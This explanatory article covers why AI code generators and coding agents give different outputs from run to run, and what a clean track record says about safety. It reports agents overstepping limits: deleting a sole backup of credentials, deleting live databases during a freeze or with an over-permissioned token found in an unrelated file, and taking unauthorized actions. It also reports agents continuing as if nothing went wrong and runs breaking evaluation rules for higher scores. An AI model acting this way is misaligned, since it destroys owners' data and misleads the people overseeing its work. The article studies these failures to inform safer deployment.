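# Non-determinism in AI code generation, and why past successful runs do not establish that the next run is safe

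## What does it mean to say that AI-written code varies from run to run?

Non-determinism in AI code generation means that the same request can produce different programs on different occasions. A person who asks a language model for a function that sorts invoices by date may get one program on Monday and another on Tuesday from the same prompt. The difference is often cosmetic. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a renamed variable or a restructured loop as mild variation and an entirely different algorithm as drastic. In the first systematic study, *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sent each of 829 programming problems to ChatGPT five times and often got back programs that behaved differently.

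People are handing AI coding tools more and more work. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites figures showing that spending on AI coding applications reached an estimated annual rate of $34 billion by September 2026, up from about $4.4 billion in 2025. People naturally expect a tool that has worked every time so far to work again. How well that record predicts the next run depends on where chance enters the process.

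### From a request to a program

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. To generate text, including code, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text as input.

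Suppose a model has written half a line of a script that deletes old files, and it assigns a 90% probability to a token that leads to "older than 30 days" and 10% to one that leads to "older than 7 days". The model draws one of them, and that token becomes part of the input for every later draw, so a small early difference can lead to a different program. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, though Ouyang and colleagues still saw variation at a temperature of zero.

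A person states the task in a request, or prompt. The model usually receives more than the request, because coding products wrap the model in a program, called the harness, that adds standing instructions, describes the available tools and passes the model's output to the computer. The model and harness together form the generator, which turns a request into code or commands. Changing either one can change the output.

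Some generators only return text. In a coding agent, the model also names an action, such as an operating system command, in a fixed format. The harness executes the action and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the request to the final code or action. A simple generator's run consists of one request and one reply, while an agent's run may repeat the cycle of action and result hundreds of times.

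The model's parameters do not change while people use it, and it keeps no memory from one run to the next. This is easy to overlook, because the usual experience with track records comes from people. An employee who has done a job twenty times has had practice. An agent that has done it twenty times begins the twenty-first run where it began the first. Some harnesses do save notes and feed them back in later, but such notes reach the model as additional input, so Gunsilius and colleagues count them as part of the request. They write the whole arrangement as

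Q = Aᵣ(D, Ξ)

where A is the generator with all its settings, r the request and accompanying files, D the data the agent finds, and Ξ (the Greek capital xi) everything that chance contributes: the token draws, other irregularities in the model's computation, and any randomness in the results of the commands. In their own setting Q is the statistical analysis that an agent settles on. For present purposes it is the program, or the action. Starting again with the same A, r and D gives a new Ξ, and so possibly a new Q. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, has a five-word version: one run is one draw. A reviewer may see passing tests and a tidy set of changes, Jarmak points out, and still have no record of whether another run would have given the same result.

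Ordinary software usually doesn't vary from run to run. Given the same input and machine state, a deterministic program follows the same steps to the same output, including any mistakes. *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*, on duncan.dev, quotes the software engineer Martin Fowler as saying that he could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get exactly the same bugs, but that a stored prompt comes with no such assurance.

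Ordinary programs can also vary from run to run, because their state includes the clock, the contents of the disk and what other programs are doing, and because some use random numbers on purpose. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, himself calls it a simplification to treat non-determinism as new to programmers, since those who build distributed systems, in which many computers cooperate over a network, have long had to cope with it. Engineers in other fields cope with it too. Fowler (2025), in *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, gives the example of structural engineers, who build in tolerances for what they cannot measure. Language models add chance to the writing of the program itself.

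### Code that is kept and code that is executed at once

Take the owner of a server who wants old temporary files removed every night. A language model can do this job in two ways.

In the first, the owner asks for a clean-up script once, saves it and has the computer's scheduler run it each night. Randomness affects what the model writes, but it ends once the owner saves the script. The script may still contain a flaw from an unlucky draw, and that flaw stays in the file and can go unnoticed until the disk holds the sort of file that triggers it. But if the machine is in the same state on two nights, the script will do the same thing on both.

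*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) proposes this arrangement for high-volume office work. The model writes the code once, and conventional software runs it after it passes a security scan, a syntax check, a trial execution and a comparison with known correct answers. In a test on 400 function-calling tasks, writing the code took about 9,600 tokens, roughly as many as calling a model each time would use over 17 transactions. But in a second test, on 5,680 invoices, one version of the saved code itself called a model to pick out fields from poorly scanned text. Results can vary again at that step, while the sequence of steps around it stays fixed.

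In the second way of working, the scheduler starts a coding agent every night with the same request. The agent looks at the disk, writes a script, runs it immediately and finishes. Nobody keeps the script, so the next night the agent writes a new one, which may differ. Each script affects the disk before anyone has read the code. The owner also doesn't get to choose among drafts. Jiang and colleagues observe that engineers who deploy an agent run it once and need it to work, rather than running it fifty times and picking the best output.

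People prefer this mainly for its flexibility. An agent can respond to a folder that did not exist when an older script was written, and Trooskens and colleagues concede that their method gives up some of that flexibility for predictability. James Pritchard, whom Fowler quotes, thinks the trade is usually worth making, because most jobs people give agents are known sequences of steps in which only one or two need a model.

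This distinction determines how many draws a record of past runs contains. Twenty nights with the saved script are one draw executed twenty times, while twenty nights with the agent are twenty draws. Much everyday programming with agents resembles the saved script, because a programmer asks for a change, inspects it and keeps it. Each request is then one draw, however many times the finished program executes.

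### Code that works and code that does harm

Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, define a service failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. This can happen because the system does not comply with its specification, or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The second cause matters a great deal for coding agents, because requests are short and leave most of the owner's wishes unstated. For example, an owner who asks an agent to "remove the old temporary files" has not told it to keep the payroll spreadsheet that somebody once saved in the temporary folder.

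A failed run may produce incorrect code, unsafe code or an unsafe action. Incorrect code does not do its job, and a test may catch it. Unsafe code or an unsafe action does harm or exposes the owner to it, even in a run that passes all its tests. For example, a run might delete data, introduce a vulnerability that an attacker can use, or exceed the agent's permissions.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how often generated code works but is insecure. Its 450 tasks, built from 150 real vulnerabilities, described the desired function without mentioning security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether it withstood a replayed attack. Six leading agents wrote working code for between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had the best combined result, wrote code that was both working and secure for 25.1%. In one of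 the paper's examples, a program that imports documents can handle every ordinary archive correctly and still let a specially crafted archive write files outside the intended folder, which a test with ordinary archives will never reveal. All the tasks come from places where programmers had already made a security mistake, and the selection favoured hard cases, so 25.1% is not an estimate for code in general. In such places, though, passing a functional test is weak evidence that code is secure.

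The gap can be just as wide with actions. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a casual request to tidy up a folder of five files. Two were trash, two belonged to the project, and the fifth was an old backup with the only copy of the passwords and keys for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the trash and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. The completion check tested only whether the trash was gone, so the run counted as a success.

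*SNARE* (2026), which extends this work to 10,000 runs, reports unauthorized actions in 19.51% of its harmless-looking tasks. Both projects use scenarios designed to contain something an agent might wrongly touch, which an ordinary folder may not have, so their percentages do not carry over to overnight runs on ordinary servers.

The harm extends beyond test folders to live databases. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes three cases. In July 2025 an agent from the company Replit deleted an application's live database during a declared freeze on changes. In February 2026 an agent moving infrastructure for DataTalks.Club worked from an outdated file and destroyed the live database along with its automatic backups. In April 2026 an agent at PocketOS ran into a credential problem during a task in a test environment, found an access token with excessive permissions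 in an unrelated file, and deleted the storage volume that held the live database and its backups. In each case the data was recovered because a copy or a means of restoring it existed beyond the agent's reach.

### Failure rate, exposure and clean record

The failure rate is the probability that a single run, under stated conditions, ends in an outcome the owner has defined as a failure. In the notation above, it is the probability, over the possible values of Ξ, that Aᵣ(D, Ξ) is such an outcome. If the data also vary from run to run, the probability covers that variation too.

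A failure rate depends on how failure is defined and on the conditions of the runs. It can't be calculated without a definition of failure, and the rate of incorrect results may be very different from the rate of unsafe ones. The conditions can matter even more. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the request contained a paragraph setting out what the agent was allowed to do. The agent overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the paragraph and 0.0% of runs with it.

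A failure rate describes a code generator, and a single program is a poor guide to that rate. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) has each model solve each task three times to test whether the vulnerabilities that researchers find in generated code are reproducible properties of the model or accidents of single samples. By contrast, one saved deterministic script on a machine in a known state either always fails or never fails, so its failure rate can only be 0 or 1.

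Exposure is the amount of opportunity for failure, measured in runs, steps or hours. If an agent runs once a night and issues forty commands each time, its exposure after twenty nights is twenty runs, or eight hundred steps if each command counts as one. Runs are a convenient unit if the owner cares whether a night went well, but steps are more useful for comparing a night of forty commands with a night of four hundred.

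A clean record is a series of runs in which nobody observed a failure, though failures may have occurred. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks that showed how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases. Among reports that showed whether the user noticed, 83% of users noticed at once, 10% found out later, and 8% remained unaware. Since harm that nobody has discovered produces no report, the true share of unnoticed failures is probably higher. An owner who never checks for missing files can have a clean record for months after an agent deletes one.

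### Twenty nights

The owner of a server has chosen an AI agent to clean it up. Every night the agent receives the same request, writes a clean-up script and runs it. Each morning the owner checks whether the agent deleted or overwrote a file that somebody still needed, and counts the night as a failure if it did. Twenty nights have passed without a failure.

The agent's failure rate is 0.2% per run, or one night in five hundred on average. This figure is invented, chosen to be small but not negligible, and the owner does not know it. Suppose for now that conditions stay the same and each night is an independent draw. About 96 in 100 owners of such an agent would see twenty clean nights in a row, so this owner's experience is common. What can the owner conclude from those twenty nights about night twenty-one and the next thousand nights?

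## Why does the same request give different code, and can this be switched off?

Most of the random variation from one night to the next arises because the software is designed to draw each token at random. The server's owner can turn this off with a setting. A smaller part comes from the way computers round numbers, and it is harder to remove, especially for someone who rents a model from a provider.

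### From scores to a token

For every token in its vocabulary, a language model computes a score, which engineers call a logit. Scores can be any number, positive or negative, so the software has to turn them into probabilities. It does this with a formula called softmax, which Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give in the form that includes temperature:

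pᵢ = e^(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ/T)

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, yᵢ is its score, T is the temperature and e is a constant, about 2.718. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Raising e to a power always gives a positive number, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. At a given temperature, only the gaps between scores affect the probabilities. At a temperature of 1, a token three points ahead of another is about twenty times as probable.

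Suppose the agent is halfway through a line of its clean-up script and there are only three possible next tokens. One has a score of 5 and leads to "older than 30 days". Another has a score of 2 and leads to "older than 7 days". The third has a score of −4 and ends the command with no age limit, which would delete everything in the folder. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 148.4, 7.39 and 0.018, which add up to 155.8. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.952, 0.047 and 0.00012.

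The software then generates a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.952, the script continues towards an age limit of 30 days. Between 0.952 and 0.99988 it continues towards a limit of 7 days, and above that it has no age limit.

The sampler divides each token's score by the temperature before taking exponentials. At a temperature of 0.5, scores of 5, 2 and −4 become 10, 4 and −8. The gaps between them double, so the highest-scoring token becomes more likely. At a temperature of 2, the gaps halve and that token becomes less likely.

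| Temperature | 30 days | 7 days | No age limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.000000015 |
| 1 | 0.952 | 0.047 | 0.00012 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.181 | 0.0090 |

The rarest token comes up about once in 111 draws at temperature 2, once in 8,500 at temperature 1 and once in 66 million at temperature 0.5. But temperature never changes how the tokens rank, so if the dangerous continuation had the highest score, lowering the temperature would make it more likely.

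Many systems also remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k truncation keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p truncation keeps tokens in order, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities add up to p. In an example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so setting p to 0.5 keeps only the first two.

In the clean-up script, a top-k of 2 or a top-p of 0.99 would remove the token with no age limit. A top-p of 0.95 would also remove the 7-day token, leaving only one token to choose from. Truncation can prevent some accidents this way, but it removes tokens based only on their probability. A harmful token with a probability of 0.047 survives a top-p of 0.99, and a harmful script can consist entirely of tokens that were each quite likely.

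An algorithm computes the random numbers from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same series. Fixing the seed therefore makes the draw repeatable without changing the temperature. Setting the temperature to zero also makes it repeatable. Both methods work only if the model computes the same scores each time.

### Why the scores themselves vary

At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and takes the token with the highest score. In theory, the same prompt should always give the same text. Atil and colleagues tested this with five models of the time, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They set the temperature to zero, fixed the seed and ran each question ten times. On some sets, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and the worst run. In college mathematics,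 GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for only half of the questions, and it did not write the same text in all ten runs for any question.

These models are old now, and the percentages may not hold for their successors. In a side experiment in the same paper, Atil and colleagues ran the small Llama-3-8B on their own graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most language models) without the usual techniques for speeding it up, and the variation disappeared. This suggested that the variation came from how hosted services run models, though the team could only guess at the details.

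*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, begins its detailed explanation with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every addition. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000, get 1,004 and round to 1,000. Adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two fours first, it would get 8, then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order of the additions changes the result. The team added up eight numbers whose exact sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different answers. Every score a language model computes depends on many such sums.

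Something must also change the order from one run to the next. He's team rejected the usual explanation, concurrency, which holds that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds up their results as they arrive. Some GPU operations do work that way, but running a trained language model normally involves none of them. As a check, the team multiplied the same two tables of numbers a thousand times on a GPU, which involves both concurrency and rounding, and got the same result to the last bit every time. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would give exactly the same outputs.

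Real servers never receive the same set of requests twice. To use the chip efficiently, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch rises and falls with traffic. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d, on a chip with two cores. If one request is alone on the chip, the software splits its sum so that both cores have work, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests arrive together, each core has whole sums to do, and computes each one as ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results may differ in their last digits.

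In this process, other customers affect the output only through the number of requests they send, and none of their text passes to anyone else. The owner of the server can neither see nor control how busy the provider is, so the effect is random to the owner. In the notation Q = Aᵣ(D, Ξ), other customers' traffic is part of Ξ.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) still gives the concurrency explanation, blaming the scheduling of parallel threads. He's team quotes the passage as an example of the explanation it rejects. The paper's measurements fit the newer explanation at least as well, because the variables changed between runs were the batch size and the type and number of GPUs.

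### When a rounding error changes the text

Most rounding errors have no visible effect. At a temperature of zero, an error in the last digits changes which token is chosen only if two tokens are nearly tied for first place. In the clean-up example, the leading token is three points ahead, so rounding would not close the gap.

Near-ties come up if the text is long enough. Horace He's team asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers split further after that.

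Yuan and colleagues recorded two runs whose answers diverged at a near-tie between two words. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, which had a different set-up but exactly the same preceding text, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

The same team measured the effect on programming by running small models at temperature zero in twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On easy problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 1.67 percentage points across the twelve combinations. The length of its answer to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 5,500 tokens. So the model's answers differed greatly between combinations, though it solved about as many problems in each.

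Those figures come from the 16-bit number format commonly used to run models, which keeps only two or three decimal digits. With a 32-bit format, the deviations shrank to 0.37 points and about 260 tokens. But 32-bit numbers take twice the memory, so Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model in 16 bits and doing only the arithmetic in 32.

Rounding also has some effect above temperature zero, where it slightly shifts the probabilities used to draw each token. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions 50 times alongside varying sets of other requests and recorded the probabilities of the ten leading tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities moved by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, and only about 1% moved by five points or more. The large shifts occurred where a token's probability was between 0.1 and 0.9. The results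 were similar across models from four companies and chips from two manufacturers.

The softmax formula explains the pattern. When a token's score changes slightly, its probability p changes by roughly p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is largest at p = 0.5 and almost vanishes near 0 and 1. If rounding raised a score by 0.1, a large change, a probability of 0.5 would rise to 0.525, while the probability of the token with no age limit would rise from 0.00012 to 0.00013. Fu and colleagues used general-knowledge questions in English and models of at most 12 billion parameters, so their percentages may not carry over to code, but the formula does. For an owner worried about a very unlikely token, the risk comes from the random draw, and rounding hardly matters.

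### What it costs to switch it off

To fix this, He's team proposed adding the numbers in the same order every time. A GPU runs small programs called kernels, one for each type of operation. The team wrote "batch-invariant" kernels, which split a sum in the same way whatever the size of the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The new kernels were slower, because a fixed way of splitting can't suit both an empty chip and a full one. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with a first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds with an improved version.

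Other engineers took up the idea within weeks. SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for running language models on servers, now have deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports that SGLang produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials of one test in normal mode, and only one in deterministic mode. SGLang's deterministic mode also accepts a seed for each request, so outputs repeat even above temperature zero. The average slowdown was 34.35%, and LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

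On a busy server the slowdown can be much larger. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which one request that needed determinism forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%. Both groups looked for a faster method. LLM-42 generates text the fast way, rechecks it at intervals with a fixed order of additions and goes back if the two disagree. CoRun processes each prompt alone and then fills every batch up to a fixed size with dummy entries, so that the software always splits the sums in the same way. On workloads that included code editing, CoRun was between 15% and 324% faster than the batch-invariant kernels. It works well if the server is nearly full, but with a single active request, most of the computation goes into dummy entries.

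These guarantees hold only under narrow conditions. CoRun's guarantee requires the same model, hardware, software, number format and number of chips. Changing any of these can change the output.

Even within fixed conditions, the deterministic modes do not always give identical results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the raw scores that vLLM and SGLang computed for the same text under different circumstances, such as when the batch was fuller or the server read a long prompt in pieces. With one small Llama model, three of the four deterministic configurations they tested gave identical scores throughout. With a small Gemma model, all four gave differing scores in every type of test. LMSYS had run its own checks on a Qwen model, and all the results matched. A difference in scores need not change the text, and Qin and colleagues note that it need not be a bug. They built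 a replacement, Vosti, with a computer-checked proof that the scores depend only on the text so far. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but it is slower than the ordinary modes.

All of this is available to people who run an open model on their own hardware. Customers of the large providers have fewer options in late 2026, and in some respects fewer than they used to have:

- OpenAI lists the seed setting as deprecated. In OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the company promises only a "best effort" and adds that "Determinism is not guaranteed". It steers new projects towards a newer interface, and a customer who asked on its forum, under the heading *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, could find no seed setting there at all. Some models do not accept a temperature either. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes this of GPT-5.
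- Google Cloud calls the results at temperature zero "mostly deterministic" and also treats a seed as a best effort.
- Anthropic warns in its documentation for programmers, Anthropic's *Method*, that results are not fully deterministic even at 0.0. Its newer models have dropped the setting. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, from a company that relays requests to many providers, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as no longer supported, and OpenRouter lists the same change for Claude Opus 4.7.
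- Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, adds that a higher limit on the length of the output generally makes responses less repeatable, seed or no seed. Atil and colleagues also found longer outputs less stable.

Cohere is an exception because it still promises, in *Temperature*, that a temperature of 0 always gives the same output. Batching can change the arithmetic, so a customer who depends on this promise should test it.

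So an owner who rents one of the leading models can at most reduce the variation, and sometimes can't do even that. An owner who runs an open model can nearly eliminate it from the model's computation. But if the model is running as an agent, the results of its commands can still vary between runs. A directory listing contains times and file sizes, a download may fail, or another program may be writing to the disk. Once a result differs, the model is working from different input, so everything it does afterwards may differ too.

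### The same answer to the same input

Even if the owner gets past all these obstacles, a perfectly deterministic agent can give the same wrong output every time. Qin and colleagues define determinism as getting scores that are identical to the last bit from the same model, set-up, prompt and random number generator state. They add that this definition is "not a functional-correctness specification".

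On night twenty-one, somebody has saved a payroll spreadsheet in the temporary folder, so the agent reads a listing it has never had as input. Determinism guarantees only that if the owner restored the disk to exactly this state and started the agent again, it would do the same thing. The agent might still delete the spreadsheet, and the twenty earlier nights are evidence about that only to the extent that those folders resembled this one.

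Like the saved script, a deterministic agent either always fails on a given input or never does, but it remains uncertain which inputs make it fail. For example, if the harmful continuation for one folder has a probability of 0.047 at one decisive token, an agent that samples its tokens would fail about once in 21 runs, while one that always takes the most likely token would never fail. If the probability for another folder is 0.52, the sampling agent would fail about half the time and the deterministic one every time. Making the agent deterministic could therefore lower or raise its average failure rate across all the folders it is used on.

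Determinism also affects how much repeated tests can reveal. If the owner copies the folder and runs a non-deterministic agent on the copy twenty times, a failure with a probability of 0.047 has a fair chance of appearing at least once. A deterministic agent would produce the same result all twenty times, so the owner would have to vary the input to learn more than the first run showed.

If a rounding error can turn "know" into "have", so can a different word in the request, which usually changes the scores far more. *PromptResponse* (2026), a paper on improving prompts for coding tasks, takes it as established that prompt design significantly affects both accuracy and consistency. The paragraph on permissions that Qu and colleagues tested made a large difference, but it gave the agent information it had lacked, so their comparison is better evidence about missing instructions than about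 phrasing. It is harder to say how often rewording alone turns a safe program into an unsafe one. The owner can keep the request constant, but nobody can do the same for the contents of a working disk, which are also input to the model.

Reproducibility is worth the overhead when something has gone wrong. If the owner has logged everything a deterministic agent received, including the results of its commands, they can replay the failed run token by token. They can see where the script went wrong, change the request and check whether the agent behaves differently on the same folder. An auditor can also confirm that a given model produced a given script. With an ordinary hosted model, the replay may not reproduce the failure, so its cause may remain unclear.

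To prevent harm, it may be more useful to limit what the variation can affect. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) separates variation inside a model call from variation in the process around it, and argues that a controlled process doesn't need every call to be deterministic. The owner could let the agent's draft scripts vary freely and use an ordinary program to block any deletion outside a fixed list of file types. The drafts would still differ from night to night, but none could delete a spreadsheet unless spreadsheets were on the list.

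## How much do repeated runs of the same coding task differ?

Two runs of the same coding task almost always produce different text. If the task is hard for the model, they often also differ in whether the code works. Researchers measure this by giving a model the same task many times and testing every result.

### An early measurement

Ouyang and colleagues took their 829 problems from CodeContests (165 competition problems), APPS (500 problems of mixed difficulty) and HumanEval (164 short hand-written exercises). They ran the five programs that ChatGPT wrote for each problem on the same tests and compared the outputs. At the default temperature (1), 75.76% of the CodeContests problems had no test on which all five programs gave the same output, compared with 51.00% for APPS and 47.56% for HumanEval. At temperature zero, the shares were 43.64%, 27.40% and 18.29%, respectively.

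Requiring all five programs to agree is a strict standard, because one odd program is enough to break the agreement. Two programs picked from the five agreed on 27% of test outputs in CodeContests and 67% in HumanEval. Disagreement also matters less when all the programs are poor, and on CodeContests the average program passed only 16% of its tests. The HumanEval results are more troubling for a user, because the average program passed 63% of its tests, but for 39.63% of the problems one of the five programs passed every test and another passed none.

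The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are long superseded. They also wrote each program in one go, without running it or correcting it.

### Ten runs of 500 tasks

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, February 2026) reports a much larger measurement, this time of coding agents. The tasks came from SWE-Bench-Verified, a collection of 500 issues reported in open-source Python projects. For each issue, an agent has to change the project's code so that it passes automated tests.

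The team tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for agentic coding) and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two harnesses, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, zero and the one the model's developers recommend. Running each of these twelve configurations ten times on all 500 tasks produced 60,000 trajectories.

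An agent's score is the share of the 500 tasks that it solves in one pass. Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. For example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym scored between 21.4% and 26.4%. Developers often report gains of two or three points from a single pass, so some of those gains may be luck. A fair comparison of two versions takes several runs of each.

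Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread in any configuration, and it lowered one model's average. DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% in R2E-Gym, and Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. Devstral-2 hardly changed in nano-agent, scoring 63.5% at its recommended temperature and 63.8% at zero. An owner who sets the temperature to zero for safety could therefore get an agent that fails more often and still varies.

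The team also compared pairs of runs token by token to find where they first differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median pair split at the fifth token at temperature 1 and at the 56th at temperature 0. Across the agents, the median split came within the first 1% of the trajectory.

In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero had the same task of adding a method to a class in Django, a web framework. Their first 93 tokens were identical. At the 94th, one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run then searched a single file, put the method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

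Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to make runs differ more, because each difference affects the steps after it. That is plausible, but they did not vary task length to test it.

### What an average score hides

Benchmark scores can differ by only a few points between runs even when results on individual tasks vary widely, because a score is an average over hundreds of tasks and good luck on one mostly cancels bad luck on another. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 500 tasks. Its score would have a standard deviation of only 2.2 points. An agent that always solves the same 250 tasks and never the others would also score 50%.

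Two measures distinguish such agents: pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. For a whole benchmark, researchers average each measure over the tasks.

An agent with an 80% chance of solving each of two tasks on any run has a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of solving a given task five times in a row, so its pass^5 is 33%. A second agent always solves one task and has a 60% chance of solving the other. Its average is also 80%, but its pass^5 is 54%, the average of 100% and 0.6⁵ (8%). Both agents have a pass@5 above 99%, so someone who looked only at the average and pass@5 would see almost no difference between them.

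In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If an agent attempts each of N tasks m times and succeeds cᵢ times at task i, the estimates are

pass@k = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Each formula looks at every possible selection of k runs from the m and counts the selections that qualify.

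For example, suppose an agent solved a task in seven of ten runs. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 21 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 21/252, or 8.3%. Because only three runs failed, every selection of five contains a success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 100%. Raising 0.7 to the fifth power would instead give 16.8%, but this method overestimates pass^5 on average, because getting more successes than expected raises the fifth power by more than getting equally fewer lowers it.

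DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run. Over five runs, it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% every time (pass^5), so it would give mixed results on 37.4% of them. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was stronger and more consistent. It solved 63.5% of the tasks in an average run, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, so it would give mixed results on 27.1%.

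The harness also mattered. In R2E-Gym, Devstral-2's average fell to 34.9%. At temperature zero in that harness, its pass@5 was 24.9 points above its single-run average, the largest gap in the experiment. Consistency therefore depends on the combination of model and harness, and a figure measured in one harness may not hold in another.

pass@k suits a programmer who can try several drafts and keep one that works. The server's owner needs pass^k, because every night's script acts on the disk. The 96% chance of twenty clean nights in a row is the agent's pass^20.

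### Different text, same behaviour

Much of the variation between runs is harmless. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, Jacopin (2026) had nine models write a Python priority queue, a data structure that returns its most urgent item first. Most models did this 50 times at temperature zero. Mistral Medium wrote 50 different files, and all of them passed their tests. Claude Opus 4.6 did the task only ten times, and its files also varied and all passed. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the same file 50 times.

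The models had written the tests for these Python files themselves, so passing them is weaker evidence. Jacopin also ran a Rust version with 28 tests supplied in the request. In ten runs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote six different files, which varied in variable names, comments and the arrangement of the code, and all of them passed. Mistral Medium again wrote 50 different files. The differences between its Python files had been cosmetic, but only 31 of its Rust files compiled.

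*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares many solutions to the same tasks and finds that they differ mostly on the surface, while their underlying structure and data flow are more alike. Programs that look different may therefore share the same mistakes, including security flaws.

Variation in behaviour can also go unnoticed when every run appears to succeed. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave agents a working program that predicts which flights will leave late and asked them to improve it. They tested three agents, each with two models, and ran each of the six combinations 52 times. They scored each result by the probability that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The original program scored 0.715.

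Every run that followed the rules improved on that score. Scores within one pairing had a typical standard deviation of 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst pairings. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on how to use the data. Five trained the program on a file meant only for evaluation, and five used information from the whole batch of flights to make each prediction.

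Those ten runs included the seven highest scores in the experiment, so a user who picked the highest-scoring run would have picked one that broke the rules. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the violations by tracing how each finished program used its data and reading the suspicious programs. If every run had a 10 in 312 chance of breaking the rules, about half of all twenty-run series would contain no violation.

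### Stronger models in late 2026

The spread has almost vanished on tasks that the newest models find easy. On harder tasks it is still wide.

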